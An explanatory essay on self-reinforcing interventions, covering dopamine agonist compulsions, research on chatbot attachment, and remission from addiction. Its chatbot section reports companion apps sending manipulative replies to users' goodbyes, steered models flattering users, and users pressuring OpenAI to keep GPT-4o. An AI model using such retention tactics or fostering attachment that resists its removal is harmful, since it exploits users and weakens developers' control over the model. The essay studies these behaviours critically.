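Corvol's team observed what doctors prescribed rather than assigning drugs at random, so the groups differed in other ways. The American Academy of Neurology's *Half of Those on Parkinson’s Drugs May Develop Impulse Control Problems* (2018) points out that younger patients are more likely both to receive agonists and to develop these disorders. Patients who have taken the drug longer have usually also been ill longer, which makes the effect of treatment length hard to interpret.

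Personality also matters. *Non-motor symptom burden in patients with Parkinson's disease with impulse control disorders*, a Spanish study, compared 613 patients with 179 people without the disease and found impulse control disorders in 12.7 per cent of the patients and 1.6 per cent of the others. The affected patients were more likely to have had such a disorder in the past or to have been impulsive before they became ill. Some of them might have had problems regardless of treatment.

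Several other findings make a causal effect likely. The Spanish researchers found that the risk rose with the dose of agonist, and the disorders often resolve after patients stop taking the drug. Fleury and colleagues also cite cases in people without Parkinson's disease, who took agonists for restless legs syndrome, fibromyalgia or a benign pituitary tumour. These cases are the best evidence that the drug can cause compulsions without the disease. The disease probably adds to the risk, because the disorders are more common in Parkinson's patients than in those with restless legs syndrome. But patients with restless legs also tend to take lower doses, which may explain some of the difference.

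An experiment on mice also suggests that drug and disease act together. Plewnia, Masini and Fisone (2024), in *Rewarding properties of L-Dopa in experimental parkinsonism*, destroyed dopamine neurons that supply the dorsal striatum and then gave the mice levodopa. The mice moved more with repeated doses and came to prefer the place where they had received the drug. Healthy mice did neither. Unlike Corvol's team, the researchers could control which subjects received the drug, but they tested levodopa rather than an agonist. The preference for the place could also reflect either "wanting" or "liking".

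### When patients crave the medicine itself

A patient who gambles compulsively while taking a dopamine agonist wants to gamble and may have no desire for the tablets. Other patients want the medicine itself and compulsively take more of it than they need to control their movements, which is called dopamine dysregulation syndrome. The same patient can have both conditions.

Dopamine dysregulation syndrome is a self-entrenching intervention in the full sense because the drug increases the motivation to keep taking it, rather than creating motivation for something else, as it can in an impulse control disorder. The syndrome usually involves levodopa or injected apomorphine, a fast-acting agonist. Patients raise their own doses, and *Neuropsychological aspects of impulse control disorders in Parkinson’s disease*, a 2026 review, reports that they often hoard the medicine. Some visit several neurologists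 to collect extra prescriptions. They continue even when the drug causes severe involuntary movements.

*Dopamine Dysregulation Syndrome and Deep Brain Stimulation of the Subthalamic Nucleus* reports that patients who overuse levodopa often say they want to avoid the anxiety, low mood or fear they feel as a dose wears off. This may well be true, but it does not explain everything, because Robinson and Berridge report that the desire for levodopa can continue, or even grow, just after a patient takes it.

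The syndrome is much less common than impulse control disorders. *Impulsive and Compulsive Behaviors in Parkinson's Disease* reports that 15 of 364 patients at a British clinic and 7 of 202 at an Italian one had it, or about 4 per cent in each. These figures could be too high, because specialist clinics may attract unusually difficult cases, or too low, because patients are reluctant to admit to the behaviour. In *The Parkinson's Real-World Impact Assessment (PRISM) Study*, a European survey, 9.4 per cent of patients reported compulsive use of their medicine. This figure probably includes milder cases, because it is based on patients' answers rather than diagnoses.

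### Dopamine release and desire for the drug

Researchers have measured dopamine release in these patients with positron emission tomography (PET). They inject raclopride, a weakly radioactive substance that attaches to dopamine receptors. Dopamine competes for the same receptors, so when a patient releases more dopamine, less raclopride attaches.

*The role of dopamine in risk taking* describes the first such experiment, in which Evans and colleagues studied patients with dopamine dysregulation syndrome. After taking levodopa, these patients released more dopamine in the ventral striatum than similarly treated patients who did not overuse their medicine. Robinson and Berridge report that patients who released more dopamine also described a more compulsive desire for the drug, but did not like it more. As a group, patients with the syndrome do not seem to like their medicine more than other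 patients do.

This result fits the incentive-sensitization theory well, and it comes from people who were taking too much of a drug. But Fleury and colleagues caution that the PET studies involved few patients and that researchers still disagree about whether repeated doses make the dopamine response grow. The patients who overused levodopa may have responded more strongly from the first tablet. In a small group, dopamine could also correlate with wanting and not with liking by chance, even if it were related to both.

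Patients with impulse control disorders also release more dopamine in the ventral striatum when they see pictures of rewards, according to *Brain Imaging and Impulse Control Disorders in Parkinson's Disease*. This response did not differ between patients with several disorders and patients with one. Fleury and colleagues consider this evidence weaker than the evidence on dopamine dysregulation syndrome, partly because gambling and binge eating may have different causes.

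Pleasure may still matter at the beginning. Some patients feel euphoric while a dose works and anxious or apathetic when it wears off. Fleury and colleagues cite a prospective study in which patients with these swings were more likely to develop both kinds of problem, and euphoria predicted the problems better than low mood did. They suggest that the pleasure of a dose may lead some people into compulsive use. This fits poorly with the view that patients mainly seek relief, but it is compatible with Robinson and Berridge's theory. A patient's early enthusiasm for the medicine may therefore be a warning sign.

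### What happens when the drug is stopped

Nirenberg (2013), in *Dopamine agonist withdrawal syndrome*, regards reducing or stopping the agonist as the most effective treatment for these disorders. In 2018, Kon, Ueno and colleagues counted only four reports on how often the behaviours remit (*The factors associated with impulse control behaviors in Parkinson's disease*).

Corvol's team followed 30 patients with an impulse control disorder who stopped their agonist. According to the American Academy of Neurology, half of them no longer had the disorder after a year. Recovery was therefore common but slow, even though the drug leaves the body within days. In an earlier study cited by Barone and colleagues, 10 of 12 patients no longer had a disorder an average of 29 months after stopping or greatly reducing the agonist.

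Reducing the dose may not be enough to stop the disorders. *Longitudinal analysis of the relation of dopamine agonist use* (Corvol, Artaud and colleagues, 2017) found that they remained common in patients who had cut their dose by more than half. In patients who had stopped completely, the disorders were no longer significantly more common than in those who had never taken an agonist, but too few had stopped to show whether their risk had returned to normal.

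Patients also recover and relapse without any planned withdrawal. *Risk factors for impulse control disorders and related behaviors in Parkinson's disease* (Barone, Antonini and colleagues, 2019) reports on the ICARUS study, which screened more than 1,000 Italian outpatients at the start and again after one and two years. About 21 per cent of those without a disorder at the start screened positive at a later visit. In the first year, 9.1 per cent of all patients went from positive to negative and 9.7 per cent went the other way, so the share who screened positive hardly changed.

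Of the 995 patients screened after a year, 286 had screened positive at the start. About 91 of these, roughly a third, no longer did. Stated as 9.1 per cent of all 995 patients, recovery looks rarer than it was, because most patients had no disorder to recover from. Barone and colleagues suggest that changes in treatment may explain some of the recovery, but they did not test this. Some patients near the cut-off may also have answered the questions differently without much change in their behaviour.

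A longer study had less hopeful results. Wirth, Goetsch, Corvol and colleagues (2024), in *Prognosis of impulse control disorders in Parkinson's disease*, followed 78 patients with an impulse control disorder and 71 without one, all of whom had taken a substantial dose of agonist for more than a year. After an average of 4.4 years, 53.8 per cent of the patients who started with a disorder still had one, and 21.1 per cent of the others had developed one. Wirth and colleagues conclude that these disorders may be chronic.

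Doctors decided to withdraw the agonist in only 19.2 per cent of the patients with a disorder and to cut it by more than half in another 12.8 per cent, so at least two-thirds kept taking half their dose or more. The study is therefore better evidence about continuing treatment than about stopping it, and it does not show that half of patients stay affected after stopping. Doctors hesitate to reduce the agonist because a patient who overcomes a gambling problem this way may become slower and stiffer. After treatment changes, 21.8 per cent of the patients with a disorder had more difficulty starting movements, compared with 8.5 per cent of the others.

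### When withdrawal prevents patients from stopping

Some patients who reduce their dose of a dopamine agonist develop symptoms that can include panic attacks, depression, sweating, pain and cravings for the drug. *Akinetic crisis and withdrawal syndromes*, a German medical guideline, compares these symptoms to withdrawal from stimulants. Levodopa does not relieve them, which suggests that they are not simply Parkinson's symptoms returning.

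Christina Rabinak and Melissa Nirenberg first described the syndrome in 2010. Of 26 patients who reduced an agonist, five developed it. Two recovered. The other three had symptoms so severe that they could not stop the drug, and they still had impulse control disorders when NewYork-Presbyterian reported the results.

In *Clinical features of dopamine agonist withdrawal syndrome in a movement disorders clinic*, Pondal, Marras and colleagues (2013) examined the records of 84 patients and found the syndrome in 13. Eight of the 13 recovered within six months, three took more than a year, and two could not stop taking their dopamine agonist. Across the two clinics, withdrawal prevented about five of 110 patients from stopping. The true share could be higher, because doctors sometimes mistake the syndrome for anxiety or depression, and some patients may never have tried to stop because they feared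 withdrawal.

In both clinics, everyone with the withdrawal syndrome also had an impulse control disorder, so the patients who most needed to stop taking the agonist were also the most likely to find stopping hard. Paolo, Pau and colleagues studied 111 patients who had reduced or stopped an agonist. Ten developed the syndrome, but six of them had no history of an impulse control disorder. Those ten had been taking much higher doses on average than the other patients, so heavy exposure to the drug may explain some of the overlap between the syndrome and impulse control disorders in the earlier studies.

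Withdrawal from dopamine agonists has no established treatment. *Advances in the Therapeutic Use of Non-Ergot Dopamine Agonists* reports that patients with moderate or severe withdrawal symptoms needed counselling and had to go back on the agonist. A patient who also gambles compulsively would then have to keep taking the drug that contributes to the gambling in order to avoid withdrawal.

### Who notices, and who acts

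Patients often fail to recognise or report the problem. Neurologist Laura Boylan, quoted by the American Academy of Neurology, says they may be ashamed, may not connect the behaviour with their illness or may not think of it as a problem. A man who has always enjoyed the occasional bet might see his increased betting as a retirement hobby. Short appointments also make it harder for doctors to raise sensitive subjects. Corvol's team found many cases because specialists asked every patient about these behaviours each year.

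Relatives may notice missing money or a change in character before the patient recognises a problem. Nirenberg advises patients to ask family and friends to watch for compulsive behaviour, and to tell their doctor promptly if it appears. She advises doctors to avoid high doses of dopamine agonists and to begin reducing the dose at the first sign of such behaviour.

Someone addicted to gambling normally has to resist the urge each time it comes, but for these patients a doctor can remove one of its causes, the medicine. This works best when the patient wants to gamble and is fairly indifferent to the tablets. Patients with dopamine dysregulation syndrome want the drug itself. They usually resist attempts to reduce it, and those attempts usually fail. A doctor who refuses to raise the dose may not know that a colleague has written another prescription.

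### Why a steady medicine can produce compulsions

Cocaine sensitizes rats most when they take it in bursts, but patients take their medicine every day on a regular schedule. In a survey that Fleury and colleagues cite, 14 per cent of patients on agonists had an impulse control disorder, compared with 7.2 per cent of those on levodopa. Fleury and colleagues explain that agonists stimulate dopamine receptors fairly continuously, whereas levodopa can produce sharp rises and falls. If the disorders depended on bursts of the drug, levodopa should cause more of them than agonists do.

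Dopamine dysregulation syndrome fits the research on rats better, because the drugs that patients overuse are mostly short-acting. Patients notice a change soon after each dose, so they can easily learn to associate the change with the tablet or injection. A drug with a steady effect produces no such noticeable change, which may explain why patients on agonists seldom crave the tablets but still develop urges for other things.

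Agonists might create those urges without sensitization. They bind strongly to the D3 type of dopamine receptor, which is concentrated in the ventral striatum, and could amplify the pull of any reward a patient encounters while the drug is active. The laser did something similar to the rats that kept returning to the shock rod. Rewards can also come in bursts even when the medicine is working smoothly, as with a slot machine's unpredictable payouts.

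Half of the patients who stopped the drug in Corvol's study still had a disorder a year later. If the explanation above were complete, their urges should have faded almost as soon as the drug wore off. Months on the drug may have sensitized them after all, or they may have formed habits that outlasted it. Many would also have kept taking levodopa, which can cause these disorders too, though less often.

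*Impulse control and correlation to dopamine agonist serum concentrations* tested extended-release tablets, which release an agonist slowly over the day, in 100 patients. The researchers took three blood samples from each patient in one day to estimate their total exposure to the drug. Patients with more ropinirole in their blood had slightly worse impulse control, but the amount of pramipexole made no detectable difference. With both drugs, patients who had taken dopamine medicines for longer had worse impulse control. Gradual sensitization would produce this pattern, but these patients' disease had also had more time to progress. The study did not compare extended-release tablets with ordinary ones, so it cannot show whether smoothing out the dose lowers the risk.

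## Chatbots that seek a relationship: liking falls while attachment grows

Dopamine agonists act directly on the brain's motivational system, whereas a chatbot can affect people only through what they read. If people can grow more attached to a chatbot while enjoying it less, an intervention may be able to sustain itself without a drug or an electrode. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial that looked for this pattern and was designed around the difference between wanting and liking. A third of the participants had already used AI for company, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, mostly through general assistants such as ChatGPT, and 4 per cent did so daily.

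### Five versions of one chatbot

The trial began with 2,028 UK adults, selected to match the population in age, gender and race. Every weekday for four weeks, participants talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes. The researchers randomly gave each person one of five versions of Llama 3.1, a language model that researchers can download and modify.

To make the versions, Kirk and colleagues trained a steering vector, a list of numbers that makes relationship-seeking replies more likely when added to the model's internal activity. Multiplying the vector by 0.5 or 1 made the model warmer, multiplying it by −0.5 or −1 made it colder, and multiplying it by 0 left it unchanged.

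The warm versions joked, described feelings and experiences of their own, and showed an interest in building a relationship, while the cold versions were formal and impersonal. Written instructions could have produced similar differences, but participants could have undone their effect by asking the chatbot to act more like a close friend or more like a tool. In tests, these requests largely overrode written instructions but hardly affected a strongly steered model.

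Steering the model to be warmer also made it tell users more of what they wanted to hear. Some of the effects that Kirk and colleagues attribute to relationship-seeking may therefore come from agreement or flattery.

The researchers also randomly assigned half the participants to discuss personal and emotional matters and the other half to discuss UK policy. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered a follow-up survey about a month later.

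### Enjoyment, attachment and wellbeing

The table compares people who talked to the two warm versions with people who talked to the two cold ones. All ratings run from 0 to 100.

| Rating | Average difference, warm minus cold | Change over the month |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.40 | The difference fell from 11 points to 4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.22 (not significant) | The difference stayed about the same |
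| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.04 | Sadness rose, slightly faster with warm versions |
| Feeling connected and understood | +10.34 | The feeling weakened, faster with warm versions |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.83 | Asked only at the start and end |

People still found the warm chatbots more engaging in the last session, but the gap had shrunk by nearly two-thirds. Ratings of the warm chatbots fell fairly slowly, by 0.17 points per session, or about three points over the month. Ratings of the cold chatbots rose by 0.19 points per session, so slightly more than half of the narrowing came from people growing to like the cold versions.

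Meanwhile, attachment grew. Kirk and colleagues measured it mainly by separation distress, or how strongly people agreed that they felt sad their conversations were finished for the week. Growing attachment is not worrying in itself, because friendships and marriages often deepen as the early excitement fades. But one would expect partners in a healthy relationship to feel better understood over time, and these participants felt less understood.

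Engagement, attachment and the intention to seek AI companionship all peaked at a multiplier of 0.5 and were lower at 1, the warmest setting. Kirk and colleagues compare this drop to the discomfort that almost-human robots can cause. With drugs, by contrast, larger doses tend to produce more dependence. A company would therefore not need to build an extravagantly affectionate chatbot to get the strongest attachment. The typical model released in 2025 behaved like a chatbot with a multiplier of 0.28, not far below the peak.

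People who used a warm chatbot for a month showed no discernible gain in wellbeing over those who used a cold one. The difference in emotional health was 0.00 standard deviations, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.05, so any real effect was probably tiny. The results for loneliness and social connection were similar. People felt slightly better immediately after talking to a warm chatbot, but this improvement shrank over the weeks.

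People who discussed personal matters ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics. They also relied on the chatbot more, and the gap in reliance grew from about 7 points in the first week to 10 in the last.

The warm chatbots seem to be self-entrenching, because they increased people's intention to seek AI companionship without improving their wellbeing. But enjoyment is also a benefit, and people still found the warm versions more engaging at the end, so some of them may have planned to do more of something they enjoyed. The trial cannot show how much of the 5.83 points this explains, because a point of engagingness is not equivalent to a point of intention.

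### One more person in 23

Averages can hide people who react differently, so Kirk and colleagues also estimated a trend for each participant. They sorted people into four groups by whether their liking and their separation distress had risen or fallen:

| | Separation distress rose | Separation distress fell |
|---|---|---|
| **Liking rose** | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| **Liking fell** | 23.0% | 18.1% |

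Kirk and colleagues say the 23.0 per cent whose liking fell while their distress rose showed signals of "dependency formation". This profile was more common among people who had talked to a warm chatbot than among those who had talked to a cold one (odds ratio 1.28). They convert this to a "number needed to harm" of 23, meaning that for every 23 people who use a warm chatbot instead of a cold one, one more will fit the profile.

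The conversion depends on how common the profile is among users of the cold chatbots. If it is 21 per cent, the odds are 0.21 ÷ 0.79, or about 0.266. Multiplying by 1.28 gives odds of 0.340, which correspond to a share of 0.340 ÷ 1.340, or about 25.4 per cent. The difference is 4.4 percentage points, or about one additional user with the profile in every 23 (1 ÷ 0.044).

Kirk and colleagues found a larger effect when they compared people who discussed personal matters with a warm chatbot with those who discussed politics with a cold one. The odds ratio was 1.70 and the number needed to harm was 11, which is consistent with an increase from about 18 to 27 per cent.

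Random variation alone could produce a dependency group of about this size, so the result doesn't show that nearly a quarter of users become dependent. Ratings vary from day to day for many reasons, and a very slight slope counts the same as a steep one. If nobody's feelings had really changed and the slopes reflected only random variation, about half the participants would appear to like the chatbot less, about half would appear sadder to part from it, and about a quarter would show both changes and be placed in the dependency group.

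The figures are no evidence that falling enjoyment and growing attachment went together, because liking and attachment tended to move in the same direction. Distress rose in 68.2 per cent of participants and liking fell in 41.1 per cent. If the two changes were unrelated, about 28 per cent (0.682 × 0.411) would fit the dependency profile, but only 23.0 per cent did.

The difference between the randomised groups is better evidence, because random variation should affect both groups equally. But the evidence is not especially strong. Kirk and colleagues got a p-value of 0.025 with a one-sided test, which can detect only an increase. A two-sided test would give about 0.05.

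The difference may also add little to what the averages already show. Liking fell with the warm chatbots and rose with the cold ones, and distress rose faster with the warm ones. Those trends alone would make more users of the warm chatbots fit the profile. "Harm" here means only that two ratings moved in opposite directions over four weeks, which many people might not consider harmful.

### Is sadness at parting a kind of "wanting"?

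Kirk and colleagues treat separation distress as a measure of wanting, but it differs considerably from the pull of incentive salience. Someone can be sad to leave a friend yet feel no urge to call them the next day, and a smoker can be strongly drawn to a cigarette without feeling sad when it is finished. A rating also reflects whatever else the person has in mind, as with the drinkers in Chicago.

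Another question in the trial, closer to "wanting", asked whether people wished they could talk to the chatbot about problems or decisions between sessions. Kirk and colleagues combined the answers with those to a question about whether people had used the chatbot's information or advice. Warm chatbots raised the combined score by only 2.71 points.

Separation distress rose mainly in the last week. On the first three Fridays, "finished this week" meant a break until Monday, but on the last Friday it meant losing daily access to the chatbot. People may have become more attached over the month, or the final question may have been about a greater loss.

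The researchers also measured behaviour. At the end, they told participants that the servers would be shut down, and let them either say goodbye to the chatbot or finish immediately. Saying goodbye took extra time without extra pay, and 44 per cent did it. These participants had reported much more separation distress than those who left immediately. But users of warm chatbots were not significantly more likely overall to say goodbye than users of cold ones. The rate peaked at moderate warmth, but it was also fairly high with the coldest chatbot. Nearly 16 per cent of those who said goodbye to the coldest version felt more negative about it afterwards, compared with 2 to 3.5 per cent for the other versions.

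People were about twice as likely to say goodbye after a month of conversations as after a single conversation. This could be a sign of growing attachment, but the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two studies, so the groups may have differed from the start. People also have more reason to be polite after a month of acquaintance.

The trial's design ruled out the behaviour that most clearly separates addiction from affection. Participants were paid to talk to the chatbot on a fixed schedule, so they could not use it more and more, give up other activities for it, or try to cut down and fail. The trial is therefore good evidence that a chatbot's style changes how attached people feel, but much weaker evidence about "wanting".

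### Apps that respond to a goodbye with pressure

Outside the laboratory, some chatbots make it harder to leave. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested six companion apps, which offer friendship, romance or emotional support. They used a language model to play the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with the app and then sent a goodbye. After 200 goodbyes to each app, they counted the replies that tried to keep the user there by emotional manipulation:

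| App | Manipulative replies |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The first five apps produced such replies 37.4 per cent of the time on average. Some replies suggested that the user was leaving too soon or that the chatbot would suffer, and others hinted at something the user would miss by leaving. Flourish, a wellbeing app run by a public benefit corporation, produced none, so a companion app can evidently operate without them.

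To test whether such replies work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 adults talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. After a neutral reply, people stayed another 16 seconds on average. When the chatbot replied that it wanted to say one more thing before they went, they stayed 98 seconds. Replies in which the chatbot expressed neediness or pretended to grab the user by the arm also kept people longer than the neutral reply, but for less than 98 seconds.

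A second experiment compared the hint with a neutral reply. After a 15-minute conversation, average curiosity was about 68 out of 100 with the hint and 52 with the neutral reply, while enjoyment was about the same, at 57 and 58. The hint therefore made people more inclined to continue without making the conversation more appealing. But the enjoyment questions were about whether continuing would be fun, so they measured expected pleasure rather than "liking".

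This works differently from addiction. The hint was as effective after five minutes of conversation as after 15, so it didn't require long exposure or an established attachment. Politeness was also a large part of the reason people stayed. De Freitas and colleagues read 250 conversations in which people had replied to a manipulative message, and in about three-quarters of them the person said again that they wanted to leave. Many did so politely, and some reassured the chatbot. The extra time was short, and all the participants left within ten minutes because the experiment ended then.

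The tactic also requires the user to say goodbye. Across three sets of real conversations, only 12 to 23 per cent included a goodbye, and users who had exchanged more messages were more likely to say one. The people who talk most would therefore get these replies most often.

Companies have little reason to avoid the hint, which was the most effective tactic. De Freitas and colleagues showed the replies to another 1,137 people. The needy and coercive replies made people more inclined to stop using the app and to criticise it, but the hint did not, even though people recognised it as more manipulative than a neutral reply.

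### When OpenAI withdrew a model

Users' reactions to losing a chatbot also provide evidence about attachment. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, with GPT-5. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and OpenAI restored the old model within days. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 after about two weeks' notice (Wu, 2026, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*).

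Some users described the change as a bereavement. One Japanese user, quoted in *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), cried all morning and felt they had lost a bond with a friend. Other comments in the collection were only about performance, such as GPT-5's weaker reasoning on some tasks.

Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 English posts from the first nine days of the protest. About 27 per cent expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13 per cent said that people depended on it for work or other tasks. Some posts did both. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so a few very active people may have shaped the results. Wu collected far more posts, 61,846 over eight months. Both samples came from searching for the hashtag, which users who accepted the change had little reason to use, so neither study can show what share of GPT-4o's users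 were attached to it.

Grief also doesn't show that the attachment exceeded the benefit. Many users gave practical reasons for protesting, and Lai found that the way OpenAI made the change added to the anger, because users had lost the right to choose. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) notes that users called the newer models "cold" and "robotic", but that no published study had tested the claim. If the newer models were worse at giving comfort, it was reasonable to want the old one back.

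*Empathy Is Not What Changed* cites a researcher who sees a danger in the protest itself, because a model that is very good at responding to people's emotions may lead them to oppose its removal. This would be an unusual form of self-entrenchment, in which users preserve the intervention by pressuring whoever controls it. Users succeeded in August 2025, whatever their reasons, but failed in February 2026. OpenAI could remove the model without each user having to resist it, much as a doctor can withdraw a dopamine agonist.

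How much a person loses when a companion changes or shuts down may depend on what they believe it is. Wang, Pang and Hui (2025), in *'My Dataset of Love'*, quote a Chinese woman who had been in a relationship with an AI partner for six months. She believed that he had a soul and that she could still feel his essence when the model changed and he began to speak differently. For users like her, withdrawing a model might not end the attachment. Lai describes an earlier study by Jaime Banks of people who used Soulmate, a companion app that shut down. Some tried to recreate their companion on another service, while others mourned it as dead.

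### People who stopped

Some people stop using chatbots on their own. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed 439 chatbot users, and 108 of them, about a quarter, had stopped by the follow-up. Sustained use for companionship predicted lower wellbeing, partly because people who used chatbots this way had less contact with other people. The study did not assign anyone to use or avoid a chatbot, so people who were already becoming isolated may have turned to one for company.

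For people who consider themselves addicted, stopping can be harder. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) distinguishes people who escape into roleplay, people who treat the chatbot as a companion and people who keep pursuing questions with it. Deleting the app or account worked for some but not others. Building real relationships helped all four companion users who reported trying it, but none of the three roleplayers who did. Writing stories, drawing and gaming seemed to suit the roleplayers better.

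Seven people are too few to show which remedy works. But if a substitute that meets the same need removes the desire for the chatbot, the need probably explains much of that desire, because strongly sensitized "wanting" for the chatbot itself should be harder to satisfy with something else.

The best evidence on stopping comes from *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, a randomised trial by Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026). They asked 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked the main services, and the researchers checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages. Of those in the 14-day group who completed the final survey, 81 per cent had complied.

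The people who stopped for two weeks became less lonely than the others, by 0.10 standard deviations. They also saw more people in person. Some said they had asked relatives or colleagues for help they would normally have sought from AI. Their emotional state did not change significantly, so there was no sign that stopping caused much distress on average.

Two weeks after the trial, they were still 0.16 standard deviations less lonely. They also reported using AI less than the other group, but the ChatGPT records that some participants shared showed no significant difference. The lasting reduction may therefore partly reflect how people remembered or described their use.

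Zhao and colleagues think AI had been displacing everyday contact with people. Kirk and colleagues also suggest that displacement may fit their results better than severe addiction does. A convenient service could displace human company because it is always available, even if nobody feels a strong pull towards it.

Dropout makes the estimates less certain, because 86 per cent of the 14-day group completed the final survey but only 74 per cent of the one-day group did. The participants were also unlike the people who grieved for GPT-4o, since about 84 per cent used ChatGPT mainly for productivity and a fifth had never used AI socially. To join the trial, they had to be willing to give up AI for 40 dollars a week. People who could not bear the idea of stopping would have refused, and they are the users most likely to have a self-entrenching attachment.

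## How many people leave addiction: Vietnam soldiers and national surveys

Most of the people who tried to give up ChatGPT for two weeks managed it, but they had volunteered to stop, and heroin is a harder test of whether people can quit. In 1971 the US government feared that many soldiers were about to come home from Vietnam addicted, and it paid for a study of what happened to them. Very few were addicted a year later. Surveys of the general public have since found that most people who become addicted to a drug eventually reach remission, which means they no longer meet the criteria for the disorder. With alcohol and cigarettes this often takes decades, though, and doctors who treat heroin users see much less recovery than the surveys suggest.

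### American soldiers in Vietnam

Two members of Congress returned from Vietnam in 1971 claiming that 10 to 15 per cent of American servicemen there were addicted to heroin. President Nixon put Jerome Jaffe in charge of drug policy, and Jaffe had the military test soldiers' urine for opiates before they flew home. A man who tested positive had to go through detoxification, which delayed his return by two weeks, but received no other punishment. Jaffe also asked the sociologist Lee Robins to find out how the men fared afterwards. *Lee Robins' studies of heroin use among US Vietnam veterans* (Hall and Weier, 2016) describes her work.

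Robins took a random sample of 450 enlisted men who came home in September 1971, and another 450 who had tested positive that month. Her team interviewed 95 per cent of them 8 to 12 months after their return and got a urine sample from 92 per cent. The high rates matter because men who had gone back to heroin were probably the hardest to find. The urine tests generally agreed with what the men said.

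| In the random sample | Share of all men |
|---|---|
| Used any opiate in Vietnam | 43% |
| Used heroin in Vietnam | 34% |
| Had withdrawal symptoms there for two days or more | about 20% |
| Used heroin after returning | 10% |
| Used it more than weekly for over a month after returning | 2% |
| Became addicted again after returning | just under 1% |

Researchers usually count the 20 per cent of men with withdrawal symptoms as having been addicted in Vietnam. More than half of those who used opiates there had no such symptoms. About nine in ten of the men who tried heroin at home did not become addicted in the first year.

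Accounts of the study give either 1 per cent or 5 per cent as the share still addicted, depending on whether they count all the men or only the 20 per cent who had been addicted in Vietnam. Just under 1 per cent of all the men were still addicted, which is about 5 per cent of the smaller group, the figure used in *Bridging the Gap between Philosophers of Mind and Brain Researchers*. Neither figure includes men who relapsed later. Bet On It, a newsletter, quotes Robins's report that her team interviewed 91 per cent of the random sample twice, covering three years in all. According to Hall and Weier, 2 per cent of the men were addicted at the later interview and 5 per cent had been addicted at some point since coming home. Even if all of that 5 per cent had also been addicted in Vietnam, three-quarters of the men addicted there had stayed free of addiction for three years.

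### Why so few went back to heroin

In Vietnam, heroin was about 90 per cent pure and cost around six dollars a day. When the men came home to the United States, a street bag cost 20 dollars and was about 10 per cent pure. Two-thirds of the users in Vietnam had smoked heroin in cigarettes and only 9 per cent had injected it. Smoking the weaker American heroin would have wasted most of it, so a man who wanted to continue would have had to pay more and inject it.

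The men had also left behind the places and people they associated with heroin. They had used it mostly behind the lines or on leave, to get high and to cope with boredom, homesickness and poor sleep. Robinson and Berridge's theory predicts much weaker "wanting" in a place without drug cues. Most had used heroin less than daily, and intermittent use causes the most sensitization in rats, so some may have come home with a sensitized response that little in their surroundings could trigger.

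The men continued to use cannabis, amphetamines and barbiturates at about the same rates as before, though they should have cut down on these too if the change of place explained everything. Hall and Weier point out that cannabis was easy to get at home and much more acceptable than heroin, so they give most weight to price, purity, availability and social approval. They also describe a heroin epidemic in Australia, where users had not moved from one country to another. Cheap, pure heroin that people could smoke spread to the middle classes in the early 1990s, and use fell after the supply suddenly shrank at the end of 2000. This is fairly good evidence that supply matters. The change of place could still have helped the soldiers stop using heroin, since they may have kept using cannabis because it had as many cues at home as in Vietnam.

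Supply cannot be the whole explanation either, because most veterans said heroin was easy to get where they lived. When Robins asked why they did not use it, they mainly mentioned fear of addiction, health damage or arrest, and the strong disapproval of friends and family.

The soldiers also differed from the heroin users American doctors usually saw. At home, heroin appealed mostly to poorly educated young people in large cities, often from families with a history of crime and drug use. In Vietnam it reached a much broader group, most of whom used it for less than a year. The veterans who became addicted again were more like the doctors' usual patients, because they had used opiates and other illicit drugs before the war and had injected heroin during it. The low relapse rate therefore comes mostly from ordinary young men who used heroin briefly and fairly lightly, and it may not hold for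 people who have injected for ten years.

Some veterans who gave up heroin were addicted to alcohol after they came home. About one in four veterans had been heavy drinkers with symptoms before Vietnam. The share fell to one in six during their service, when the army allowed enlisted men only beer. Three years after their return, more than a third had a serious problem with alcohol, which was especially common among those who had used heroin. Hall and Weier suggest that some heavy drinkers had switched to heroin in Vietnam and switched back to alcohol at home.

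### Years to remission in the general population

Soldiers leaving a war are an unusual group, so national surveys are a better guide to how people normally leave addiction. The National Epidemiologic Survey on Alcohol and Related Conditions (NESARC) interviewed about 43,000 American adults in 2001 and 2002. Interviewers asked whether they had experienced any of seven signs of dependence, such as tolerance, withdrawal and failed attempts to stop, and when each sign had begun and ended. A person with three or more signs in the same year counted as dependent.

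Lopez-Quintero, Hasin and colleagues (2010), in *Probability and predictors of remission from lifetime nicotine, alcohol, cannabis, or cocaine dependence*, used these answers to estimate how long people stayed dependent. The psychologist Gene Heyman obtained their data, and Heyman (2013), in *Quitting Drugs*, gives the following figures:

| Drug | Years until half were in remission | In remission after 10 years | In remission after 15 years |
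|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine | 4 | 79% | 89% |
| Cannabis | 6 | 69% | 81% |
| Alcohol | 16 | 40% | 49% |
| Cigarettes | 30 | 20% | 28% |

People typically become dependent at about 20, so most of those who were dependent on cocaine or cannabis had stopped using it heavily by 30. These figures count people as recovered only if they were in remission when interviewed, so anyone who had recovered and then relapsed counted as still dependent. Someone who had quit cocaine but become dependent on alcohol still counted as in remission from cocaine. Heyman doubts that such switching explains much of the recovery, because dependence on illegal drugs as a whole also becomes much rarer with age.

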